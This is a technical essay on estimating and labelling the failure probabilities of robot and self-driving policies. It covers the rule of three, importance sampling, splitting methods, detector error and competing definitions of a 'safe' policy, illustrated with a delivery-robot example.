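If a policy reaches no unsafe state in n independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, its probability of reaching one in a run, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99<sup>n</sup> is below 0.05. The same claim requires 473 runs if one fails and 628 if two fail.

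*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200 km of automated driving on real roads with no disengagements, meaning the human driver never took over. If we treat each kilometre as an independent run, the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5% per kilometre. The result is compatible with disengagements as often as every 67 km.

A policy that meets a limit can easily fail a test of it. On the long route, p is 0.50%, well below 1%, but the robot has only a 22% chance of making 299 deliveries without a fall. For a policy with p = 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every fall will eventually see 299 deliveries in a row without a fall from almost any robot.

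A series of test runs without a failure can be nearly worthless as evidence if the runs are dependent. Suppose one building in ten has a loose mat at the top of the stairs, and the robot always falls in those buildings and never in others. A tester who makes 100 deliveries in each of three buildings has 300 runs but only three independent observations of whether a building has a loose mat. There is a 73% chance that none of the three does, in which case the tester sees no falls in 300 runs and concludes that p is below 1%, when it is 10%.

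### The cost of measuring a rare failure

The rule of three gives an upper limit, not an estimate. For an estimate, the error has to be small compared with p itself. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the relative standard error and the number of runs that follows from it:

$$\frac{\text{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}, \qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2},$$

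where ε is the relative standard error the tester wants. With p = 0.000001 and ε = 10%, n is about 100 million. At one minute per run, this takes 190 years. A simulator that finishes a run in one second would need 28 hours on 1,000 processors. For p = 0.000000001, the number of runs rises to 100 billion.

The relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however small the failure probability p is. At one failure per million runs, observing 100 failures takes 100 million runs on average.

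Setting an upper limit on p takes fewer runs, since about 3 million runs without a failure are enough to claim that p is below one in a million. Even this can require too much testing to be practical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of driving without one. The company should not release a car whose probability of an accident is above one in 100 million per mile. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without an accident.

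A shorter test is likely to create a false sense of safety. If a policy fails with probability p, a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 1/p runs and a 13.5% chance in 2/p runs. (The paper's appendix puts the second figure above 50%, which contradicts its own formula.) General-purpose error bounds are too loose to help. After 299 runs without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality, which machine learning researchers often use to justify a test set, gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure probability, while the binomial calculation gives 1%.

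### A failure predictor learned from weaker policies

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed how this affects trained policies. In one of their two simulated tasks, a humanoid had to stay standing, and a run failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. In the other, a car had to drive around a randomly generated track without hitting a wall.

The humanoid policies took fewer than 300,000 runs to train. Five of them were tested after training, and their median failure rate was about one fall in 110,000 runs. A tester who did 300,000 random runs of a policy with that failure rate would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

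The problem is worse when the aim is to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy from different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked by failure rate. Split evenly, 500,000 test runs give each version 10,000, and 10,000 runs without a failure show only that p is below about 0.03%. Choosing the latest version would not have solved this, because a separate measurement with 160,000 runs per version found that safety did not improve steadily over training.

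Their proposed method uses the failures that happened during training, when the policy was weaker. They trained a neural network on records already produced while training the policy. Each record contained the starting condition, the stage of training, whether the run failed and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise in the actions. The network learned to predict the probability that a given version of the policy fails from a given start.

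The predictions can be useful even if they are all too high. Suppose the probability of a fall is the product of two factors, the difficulty of the starting pose and the weakness of the policy. Weaker policies provide plenty of data on difficult poses. If the network misestimates the weakness of the final policy, every prediction is off by the same factor, so the ranking of the poses doesn't change.

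To search for failures, the program draws 10,000 random starting poses and runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until a run fails. For the median humanoid policy, this took 33 runs, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In the driving task, it took 5 instead of about 1,000. The saving in time was smaller because the network also needed training, but the search was still 61 times faster for the humanoid, where random testing took an average of 77 hours to produce one fall.

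A simpler approach is to retry every start that led to a failure during training. For the median humanoid policy, this found a fall after about 10,000 runs. For one of the five policies, it found no falls, although that policy could still fall from other poses.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

A fall within 33 runs doesn't mean that p is 3%, because the program chose the most dangerous poses it could find. Importance sampling corrects for such a choice. Let P(x) be the probability of condition x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The tester gives each failure a weight:

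$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,C_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where C<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If the test includes a condition 50 times too often, each failure in that condition counts for one fiftieth. The weighted average still equals p on average, provided that Q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

For example, a self-driving car drives on icy roads in 1% of its trips and on dry roads in the other 99%. A tester runs half the tests on ice.

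| | Icy road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips in use, P | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of failure, f | 10% | 0.001% |
| Share of tests, Q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of a failure, P/Q | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The true probability is p = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.101%. With random testing, the variance of a single run's result is p(1 − p), or 0.00101. With the weighted test, it is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.02^2 + 0.5 \times 0.00001 \times 1.98^2 - p^2 \approx 0.0000386,$$

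which is about 26 times smaller. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 3,800 runs instead of 99,000.

Half is almost exactly the best share for ice. If f(x) is the probability of failure in condition x, the variance of one weighted run is

$$\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{Q(x)} - p^2.$$

A small increase in Q(x) reduces this at a rate of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)². If the rate were higher for ice than for dry roads, the tester could reduce the variance by moving some tests from dry roads to ice. At the best division, the two rates are equal, so Q(x)² is proportional to P(x)² f(x), and

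$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

A failure is 10,000 times as likely on ice, and the square root of 10,000 is 100. The ratio of tests on ice to tests off ice is therefore 0.01 × 100 to 0.99 × 1, so 50.3% of the tests are on ice.

Testing each condition in proportion to its contribution to p, without the square root, would put 99% of the tests on ice and give exactly the same variance as random testing. The few tests on dry roads would each carry a weight of 101, so a single failure there would distort the estimate.

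The square root matters because the outcome is still partly random after the tester has chosen the condition. If the condition fully determined the outcome, f would be 0 or 1 everywhere, so it would equal its own square root. The best test would then use only conditions that lead to failure, each in proportion to how often it occurs.

Uesato and colleagues replace f with their predictor's output. Their program draws a random start, accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted risk, and weights the result. The table shows how many runs each method needed to have a 95% chance of producing an estimate within a factor of three of the true value.

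| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |

The true values came from 20 million random runs of the humanoid and 5 million of the car. A factor of three is a wide margin. For a policy that falls once in 110,000 runs, any estimate between one in 330,000 and one in 37,000 would count as correct.

### Failures that the test never reaches

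Suppose low sun also occurs on 1% of the car's trips and also causes failures 10% of the time, so the true p is about 0.2%. The predictor assigns low sun a very low risk, so the program uses it in only 0.01% of the tests. A set of 1,000 runs then has about a 1% chance of including a failure in low sun. Without one, the estimate usually comes out near 0.1%, half the true value, and the data contain no sign of the missing risk. When one does occur, it has a weight of 100 and adds ten percentage points to the estimate. Over many sets of runs, these rare, large overestimates balance the common underestimates, so the estimates are correct on average even though almost every one is wrong.

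*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It can also arise when a program adjusts its sampling as it runs. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a two-dimensional example with three separate failure regions, where such programs can easily miss the third and give a biased estimate.

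One precaution is to draw half of the tests from ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of random testing. Corso and colleagues describe this technique, defensive importance sampling, which dates from 1995. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if the random tests produce several failures. Neither precaution catches a failure that the weighted tests miss if it is also too rare for random tests to find. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a weighted estimator with an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs.

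Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against millions of random runs, but a tester who uses importance sampling because that many runs are impractical cannot.

The predictor can also miss a failure because the policy has changed. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new one near the end, earlier versions of the policy provide no examples of it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. For the humanoid, they made such misses less likely by using a network that predicts a higher risk for poses unlike any in its data.

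A simulator, like a model, can leave out a danger, and then no sampling method will find it. Stanford AI Lab explains that estimating a failure probability requires a model of how likely different disturbances are, which comes from experts or real-world data. If a simulator contains only dry roads, the estimate for the car is 0.001% instead of 0.1%.

A wrong frequency is easier to correct. If ice turns out to occur on 5% of trips rather than 1%, the tester can change the weight for icy roads from 0.02 to 0.1 and the weight for dry roads from 1.98 to 1.9. The same test runs then give an estimate of about 0.5%. Changing the weights works only for conditions that the test included. Road tests include whatever happens on those roads, but 200 km of driving contains very few rare events.

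### Changing probabilities during a run

In the examples so far, the tester chooses only the starting conditions. In a long run, something can go wrong at any step, so a sampler may need to change the simulator's probabilities throughout. The weight of a run is then the product of the weights from each step.

The delivery robot has a perfect sampler. On the short route, raise the probability of moving from the corridor to the edge from 0.1 to 0.6, and remove the move to the depot. At the edge, raise the probability of a fall from 0.1 to 0.85. Every run now ends in a fall, and a run that goes straight to the edge and down the stairs has a weight of

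$$\frac{0.1}{0.6} \times \frac{0.1}{0.85} = \frac{1}{51},$$

which is exactly p. Runs with detours have the same weight, so a single run gives the right answer. Unfortunately, working out the 0.6 and the 0.85 requires the reach probabilities from the corridor and the edge, which are what the tester wants to know.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Practical methods approach the perfect sampler in stages. Corso and colleagues' program starts with a low threshold for what counts as a failure, so that some runs always exceed it. It then shifts the sampler towards those runs, raises the threshold and repeats. The sampler is a policy whose actions are the disturbances, and they train it with methods borrowed from reinforcement learning.

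Delecki and colleagues also make the disturbances depend on the current state. For instance, when an upside-down pendulum leans to one side, their sampler learns to push it further that way. Their estimates on four simulated systems were more accurate than those from random testing and earlier importance sampling methods. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) instead fits a surrogate, an approximation of the system that takes less compute to run, and uses it to decide where to test next.

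Long runs are difficult because the weights of their steps multiply. If the sampler makes each step 10% less likely than in real use, a 100-step run has a weight of about 38,000. A few such runs can dominate the estimate.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting methods leave the simulator's probabilities unchanged and divide the rare event into more common stages. On the short route, the delivery robot reaches the edge with probability 1/6. Once there, it eventually falls with probability 2/17, so the overall probability of a fall is 1/6 × 2/17 = 1/51. A program can estimate the two probabilities separately by saving runs that reach the edge and starting new runs from there.

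The reduction in runs is much greater for rarer events. Suppose a failure with probability one in a million consists of six stages, each with probability 0.1. If the stages are independent, estimating the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 5,400 short runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million complete runs.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) describes two common versions of importance splitting. Fixed Effort starts each new stage from the runs that reached the next level in the previous stage. RESTART splits runs as they get closer to the rare event and merges the copies when they fall back below a level.

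Both need a score that shows how close a run is to failure, and their efficiency depends heavily on where the designer places the levels. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) also points out that these methods often need careful design. Splitting is no help if the failure has no intermediate stages, as when someone knocks the robot straight from the corridor down the stairs. Uesato and colleagues rejected a related method, subset simulation, because their program observed only whether a run failed. (The lowest height of the humanoid's head might have served as a score.)

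### Recent results for automated driving and robots

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The software follows a hierarchy of rules rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the testing problem is the same. In their simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts its apparent position. The truck never collided with the other vehicle in 2,000 random runs, so by the rule of three, p was below about 0.15% under that noise.

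They then tried two learned samplers. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find likely noise that causes a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the noise that brought the vehicles closest together.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | None | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
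| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing had a higher collision rate than the diffusion model, but it tended to find variations on a single pattern, and its collisions required noise that was much less likely to occur. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied and more plausible. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

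Neither 94.6% nor 3% is an estimate of p, because both samplers are designed to find collisions and Warner and colleagues did not weight the results. They also chose the noise as an upper bound on what a sensor that meets its specification would produce, so even a correctly weighted estimate would be for a worse sensor than the truck should have.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use weighted tests to estimate failure rates. Like Uesato and colleagues, they train a network to predict failures, but they use runs of the current policy and update the network as the policy improves. The predictions determine which situations the policy practises on. For a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground, the estimated failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000. Measuring the lower figure with a 10% relative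 standard error would take about 680,000 random runs.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picks up a banana and puts it down elsewhere. The weighted failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, but these figures come from only 50 trials with very unequal weights. They report an effective sample size of 12.44, so the weighted trials are about as informative as 12 equally weighted ones. As a rough guide, 12 ordinary trials without a failure would still leave an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate. He and colleagues tested the policies on the same scenes, which should make the comparison more reliable than either figure alone, but they describe the estimates as imprecise.

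## What the labels "safe" and "unsafe" mean

Proofs and tests give a number or a range for p. Someone deciding whether to use a robot usually needs a yes-or-no answer, which they can get by comparing p with δ. Researchers call a policy "safe" or "unsafe" based on this comparison, but they also apply the words to states, actions and single runs.

| What has the label | Who or what assigns it | What "unsafe" means |
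|---|---|---|
| A state | The designer, with a list or a rule | The state is in U |
| An action in a state | A person or a calculation | The action can lead to U, on the next step or later |
| A trajectory | A person or a detector watching the run | This run entered U |
| A policy | A comparison of p with δ | p is above δ |

A policy and its trajectories can have different labels. With δ = 1%, the short route is an unsafe policy because p is 1.96%, even though about 98% of its trajectories are safe.

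### Doomed states

A doomed state is a state outside U from which every choice of actions leads into U. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall and moving at 100 mph. If U contains only collisions, the car's state is outside U because the car has not crashed yet, but nothing the driver does can prevent the crash.

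The designer chooses U, but which states are doomed depends on how the world works. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² and cannot steer around the wall. It needs v²/(2 × 8) metres to stop, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 100 mph, this is 125 metres, so every position closer than that is doomed. At 50 mph, the distance is 31 metres. The state therefore has to include the car's speed, because a position 60 metres from the wall is doomed at 100 mph but not at 50 mph.

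A state is doomed only if no policy can avoid reaching an unsafe state from it. A car that starts 500 metres from a wall will crash under a policy that never brakes, but its starting state is not doomed because another policy could stop the car in time.

Researchers use the term "unsafe state" in different ways. Castellano and colleagues use it for doomed states. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, use it only for states where a violation is already happening, such as being in a hole in a frozen lake.

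### Labels for actions

Anisimov and colleagues call an action unsafe if there is any chance that the next state is in U. This definition covers only one step. If the car makes ten decisions a second, it travels 4.5 metres per step at 100 mph. At 30 metres from the wall, no action causes a crash on the next step, so every action counts as safe even though the car can no longer avoid the wall.

To exclude cases like the car, they assume that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one. From any state outside U, a policy can then stay out of U forever by always choosing a safe action.

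In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues take the largest set of states outside U in which some policy can stay forever. They call an action safe only if every possible next state is in that set. Accelerating towards the wall is therefore unsafe if it could leave the car too little room to stop.

The two rules label the delivery robot's routes differently. Under the one-step rule, both routes are safe actions because neither leads directly from the corridor to the bottom of the stairs. Under the rule used by Oh and colleagues, both are unsafe because either can take the robot to the edge, where it may fall. If the robot could also wait in the corridor without any risk, waiting would be its only safe action under this second rule, and a robot that took only safe actions would never deliver the parcel.

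### The binary Bellman equation

Castellano and colleagues calculate action labels with an equation that looks ahead without a time limit. In their model, an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, s′. Let i(s) be 1 if s is in U and 0 otherwise, and let b(s, a) be 1 if action a in state s is unsafe. Then

$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 - i(s))\,\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

If s is in U, the second term disappears and b is 1. Otherwise, b equals the label of the best action available in the next state. An action is therefore unsafe if the current state is unsafe or the action leads to an unsafe state later.

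A car driving towards a wall along a row of squares shows how the label "unsafe" spreads backwards from U. Braking reduces the car's speed by one square per step, and the car then moves at the new speed. If the car is one square from the wall at speed 3, it moves two squares even if it brakes, so it crashes and every action has b = 1. If it is four squares from the wall at speed 4 and brakes, it moves three squares and arrives one square from the wall at speed 3. Every action there is unsafe, so braking at four squares is unsafe too. If the car starts seven squares from the wall at speed 4 and keeps braking, it moves three squares, then two, then one, and stops with one square to spare, so braking has b = 0.

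Castellano and colleagues also define b for a fixed policy that chooses its actions at random. Here b is 1 whenever the policy has a positive probability of entering U, so a policy that fails in 0.001% of runs gets the same value as one that fails in 99%.

Transitions in the paper's model are deterministic, so a value of 0 or 1 is enough to describe the best possible policy's risk of reaching U. If any sequence of actions avoids U, the best policy can follow it every time, so a value of 1 means that every sequence ends in U. The delivery robot's transitions are random, and even on the safest route it has a 0.50% probability of falling. The same rule would therefore give the corridor a value of 1, the same as a state from which a fall is certain.

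The equation also has a false solution, in which every action in every state is unsafe. If b is 1 everywhere, the smallest value in the next state is 1, so both sides equal 1. The equations for p can have the same flaw.

Solutions other than the correct one can exist, but Castellano and colleagues prove that their only errors are safe states labelled unsafe. In any solution except the false one, the car can stay forever within the set of states labelled safe without entering U, and no state outside that set can lead into it. For example, if two safe rooms have no door between them, a solution can wrongly label one of them unsafe. If a door leads from the second room into the first, a solution that labels the first room safe must label the second safe too.

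A neural network that learns b from its own predictions can settle on the false solution of labelling everything unsafe, because those predictions are consistent with one another. Castellano and colleagues reduce this risk by including examples that they already know to be safe. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, using safe examples close to the upright position. After training, a policy that chose at random among the actions labelled safe almost never failed. A standard method with a discount factor of 0.9999 could avoid every failure, but only with a stricter threshold that left fewer actions to choose from.

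### Labels for trajectories

A label on a trajectory describes one run that has already happened. It usually records whether the run entered U, the set of unsafe states. Prashant and Easwaran instead let the label depend on the whole sequence of states, because some violations do not show in any single state. Their example is a vehicle whose average speed exceeds a limit over a set period. If a car drives for five minutes at 40 km/h and five minutes at 70 km/h, its average speed is 55 km/h. This breaks a 50 km/h limit on average speed, even though the car is allowed to drive at 70 km/h for part of the time.

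A designer can often turn such a rule into an ordinary state label by adding memory to the state, though this makes the model larger. For example, if the state includes the distance covered and the time elapsed, U can contain every state in which the period has ended and the average speed is too high.

The result also depends on whether the label is based on unsafe states or unsafe actions. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the edge and gets back safely. It never entered U, but it took an unsafe action under the one-step rule, because moving away from the edge carries a 10% risk of a fall. On the short route, the robot avoids the bottom of the stairs in 98% of trajectories but avoids unsafe actions in only 83%, because it reaches the edge in one delivery in six.

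### Competing definitions of a safe policy

The most common definition of a safe policy is that p is at most δ. Oh and colleagues require p to be exactly zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues require p to be as low as any policy can make it, and they derive a penalty meant to achieve this.

Anisimov and colleagues call a policy safe if its greedy action, the one with the highest probability, is safe in every critical state. A state is critical if at least one action in it is unsafe. This definition does not use p.

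The table applies these definitions to the delivery robot, starting in the corridor.

| Meaning of "safe" | Short route (p = 1.96%) | Long route (p = 0.50%) |
|---|---|---|
| p is at most 5% | Safe | Safe |
| p is at most 1% | Unsafe | Safe |
| p is 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| p is as low as possible | Unsafe | Safe |
| The greedy action is safe in every critical state | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Both policies fail the greedy-action test because the edge is a critical state with only one available action, and that action can cause a fall.

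If "safe" means that p is as low as possible, the label depends on the alternatives. If someone builds a third route with p = 0.1%, the long route becomes unsafe, although the robot falls on it no more often than before. If someone blocks the long route and no other route exists, the short route becomes safe.

The greedy-action definition ignores how often a policy takes its other actions. Anisimov and colleagues use a test for a state with m safe actions. If the total probability of the safe actions, S, is greater than m/(m + 1), the greedy action must be safe. To see why, suppose an unsafe action were the most likely. Its probability would be at most 1 − S, and none of the m safe actions would be more likely. So S would be at most m(1 − S), which rearranges to S ≤ m/(m + 1).

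With three safe actions and one unsafe one, a policy can pass by giving the safe actions a total probability of 76%. But if it sampled its actions from these probabilities, it would take the unsafe one 24% of the time. The definition therefore makes sense only if the deployed policy always takes its most probable action, as Anisimov and colleagues assume.

Their method, SafeAdapt, retrains a safe policy on a new task. It restricts how far each parameter of the neural network can change, so that the policy still meets the definition on the original task. They compared it with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that were important for the original task. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice, and the new task has the holes in different places. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and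 avoids poisoned ones. The table shows how the retrained policies did on the original task, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Task | Retraining method | Critical states with a safe greedy action | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% |
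| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

A policy can choose safely in most critical states and still fail on every run, because one wrong choice on its usual path is enough. In Poisoned Apple, the wrong choices did not affect the runs, presumably because the policies never visited the states where they would have made them.

The 10% for Frozen Lake almost certainly means that one policy in ten was safe in all its runs and the rest were always unsafe, not that each run had a 10% chance of being safe. That split would give the standard deviation of 0.30 across the repetitions, which is the largest possible for an average of 0.10. The average reward was 0 in every repetition, so even the safe policy never reached its goal.

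### What a threshold hides

Geibel and Wysotzki call a state "safe" if the policy's risk from that state is below the limit. The label therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. In their 6 × 6 grid world, for example, two squares outside U are unsafe under the policy with the highest return but safe under the minimum-risk policy.

The grid has two goals, one next to the dangerous border. From one square near the middle, the minimum-risk policy heads for the more distant goal, which delays the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm finds a policy between the two extremes that keeps all 25 squares outside U safe. But the limit is 0.13, so a run from a "safe" state may still end in an error state about one time in eight.

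A threshold can also separate policies that are almost equally likely to fail. With δ = 1%, a policy with p = 0.99% is safe and one with p = 1.01% is unsafe, although over 10,000 runs they fail 99 and 101 times on average. A policy with p = 0.001% has the same label as the one with p = 0.99%, although it fails on average only once in 100,000 runs.

Training can push a policy's risk up towards the threshold. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm keeps increasing the weight on the return until the risk from some state exceeds the threshold. If riskier policies earn more reward, a policy that such an algorithm labels safe may have a p just below δ.

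The label also gives less information than p about longer use. If a user knows only that a robot is safe at δ = 1% per delivery, they can calculate that the probability of a fall in 50 independent deliveries is at most 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39%. If they also know that the robot takes the long route, where p is 0.50%, they can calculate that the probability is 22%.

### Wrong labels from tests and detectors

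Suppose a tester labels a policy safe if it completes 100 independent runs without a failure. The probability of passing is (1 − p)<sup>100</sup>:

| True p | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |

A policy with p = 1% passes 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.1% fails the test 10% of the time.

The share of bad policies among those labelled safe also depends on how many of the tested policies are bad. Suppose one policy in ten has p = 0.1% and the other nine have p = 3%. Only 5% of the bad policies pass, but they are so common that they make up about a third of the policies labelled safe.

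Detectors cause a different error. In a large test, a program may decide which runs were unsafe. If it correctly flags a share d of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the safe runs, the failure rate it reports is, on average,

$$r = d\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

Suppose a detector catches every failure and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of safe runs. If the true failure probability p is 0.01%, the detector's alarm rate r is about 0.11%, eleven times p. In 100,000 runs, there would be about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms. With a limit of δ = 0.05%, the tester would label the policy unsafe even though p is a fifth of the limit.

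If the tester knows d and f, they can correct the reported rate:

$$p = \frac{r - f}{d - f}.$$

The correction requires a very accurate value of f. If the tester knows only that f is between 0.09% and 0.11%, a reported rate of 0.11% is compatible with any p from 0 to about 0.02%. Having people check the flagged runs is often better, since there are only about 110.

Checking flagged runs doesn't reveal the failures that the detector missed. With no false alarms, a detector that misses a fifth of the failures would give a failure rate of 0.008% instead of 0.01%. This error is much smaller than the error from false alarms, but finding the missed failures would require checking nearly 100,000 unflagged runs.

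### The case for yes-or-no labels

Despite these problems, binary labels have practical advantages. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or suck up its owner's belongings. The owner can easily say whether an action is acceptable. Rating how dangerous each action is with a number would be much harder, and different people might use different scales.

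Binary labels also suit hard prohibitions. Oh and colleagues object to limits on average cost because a policy can meet them and still fail catastrophically on rare runs. They want engineers to state the conditions under which a given kind of failure never happens, and argue that this would make systems easier to audit and trust.

Their method uses a safety filter, a program that replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest safe set. They prove that if the filter is perfect and every run starts inside the safe set, a policy trained and used with the filter can get as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. In Safety Gymnasium, the filtered policies had no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

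A claim that p is zero often holds only if the environment stays within assumed limits. For example, if wind has no maximum speed, the designer of a drone has to assume one. Suppose the filter prevents every crash in gusts of up to 20 metres per second, and 0.1% of flights meet stronger gusts. Then p over all flights can be as high as 0.1%, even though the filter works as claimed.

Finally, the decision is often binary too, since a company either releases a robot or doesn't. Choosing the limit in advance also makes a bad result harder to excuse. The company can still publish p alongside the label.

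### Learning from binary feedback

Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, SABRE, learns which actions are safe from labels that a person provides. It starts with a collection of possible safety rules and discards those that contradict the labels so far. It allows an action only if every remaining rule classifies it as safe or it comes from a policy already known to be safe. For the vacuum cleaner, that policy could be to stay still. Between runs, the person provides labels in states where the remaining rules conflict, and SABRE then trains a policy to reach more such states safely.

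SABRE provably takes no unsafe actions during training and ends with a policy that takes only safe ones. With high probability, that policy also earns nearly as much as the best safe policy. The proof requires that the true safety rule be in the original collection and that some policy be known to be safe in every state. It also relies on technical assumptions about how complicated the task and the rules are.

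A yes-or-no label contains less information than a number. Suppose an owner says that moving towards the stairs is unsafe from 20 cm away and safe from 100 cm away. The boundary could be anywhere in between. If the owner instead gave scores of −2 and +6, and the score was known to rise in a straight line with distance, the robot could calculate that the boundary, where the score is zero, is at 40 cm.

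Choosing questions well reduces the number of labels needed. If the robot asks about the midpoint each time, every answer halves the uncertain interval, and six answers reduce it from 80 cm to 1.25 cm. The number of labels SABRE needs grows slowly for a similar reason. In Bennett and colleagues' bound, bringing the policy ten times closer to the best possible return takes at least ten times as many runs, but the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. In a small simulated task, SABRE asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. It took no unsafe actions and ended with almost the same return as an algorithm that ignored safety.

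Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to the assumption that a safe action is always available. Their example is a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore has to avoid such states. At every step, it requires all the remaining actions in the run to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. A requirement that covered only the current action would allow the car to enter a state with no safe action.

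LoBiSaRL instead assumes that the probability that an action is safe follows a particular kind of formula with known inputs, and that similar actions in similar states have similar inputs. It also assumes a known cautious policy that keeps the state from changing much in one step, such as driving at a low constant speed. Wachi and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the algorithm meets the requirement with high probability. In their experiments, it was safer than existing methods without losing much reward.

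These guarantees concern the labels, so they depend on the judgment of the people who supply the labels. If a person labels an action safe because its risk is only 0.01%, a policy that takes 100 such actions in a run could have a p of about 1%.

### What a policy's label has to include

With δ = 1%, the long route is safe for one delivery that starts in the corridor. Changing any one of the facts the label depends on can change it to "unsafe".

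| Fact | Value behind "safe" | Changed value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe set | Bottom of the stairs | Bottom of the stairs and the edge | p is 4.8%, so unsafe |
| Horizon | One delivery | 50 deliveries | p is 22%, so unsafe |
| Starting state | Corridor | Edge of the stairs | p is 10.4%, so unsafe |
| Limit | 1% | 0.1% | p is still 0.50%, so unsafe |
| Confidence | 95%, from 299 runs without a fall | 99%, from the same runs | The upper limit on p is 1.5%, so not shown to be safe |

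A complete label might read, "Starting from the corridor, the robot has at most a 1% probability of falling down the stairs during one delivery, with 95% confidence." This label includes a confidence level because it is based on test runs, which must resemble the deliveries the robot will make in use. If a label is based on a proof instead, it should specify the model, including any limits on the conditions, such as the strongest gust of wind the proof covers.

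## Harms and differences that one probability hides

A label such as "at most a 1% probability of falling down the stairs during one delivery" does not show how severe a fall would be. A robot that slips off the bottom step may only dent its case, while one that falls down a whole flight may be destroyed or injure somebody below. Both runs enter U, so they count equally towards p.

### Severity and expected harm

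Severity is how much harm an unsafe event does. Suppose policy A has a 1% probability of denting the robot, which does 1 unit of harm, and policy B has a 0.1% probability of destroying it, which does 1,000 units. Neither policy causes any other harm.

| | Policy A (dents) | Policy B (destruction) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach probability, p | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harm when it happens | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm per run | 0.01 | 1 |
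| Average harm in the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 100 |
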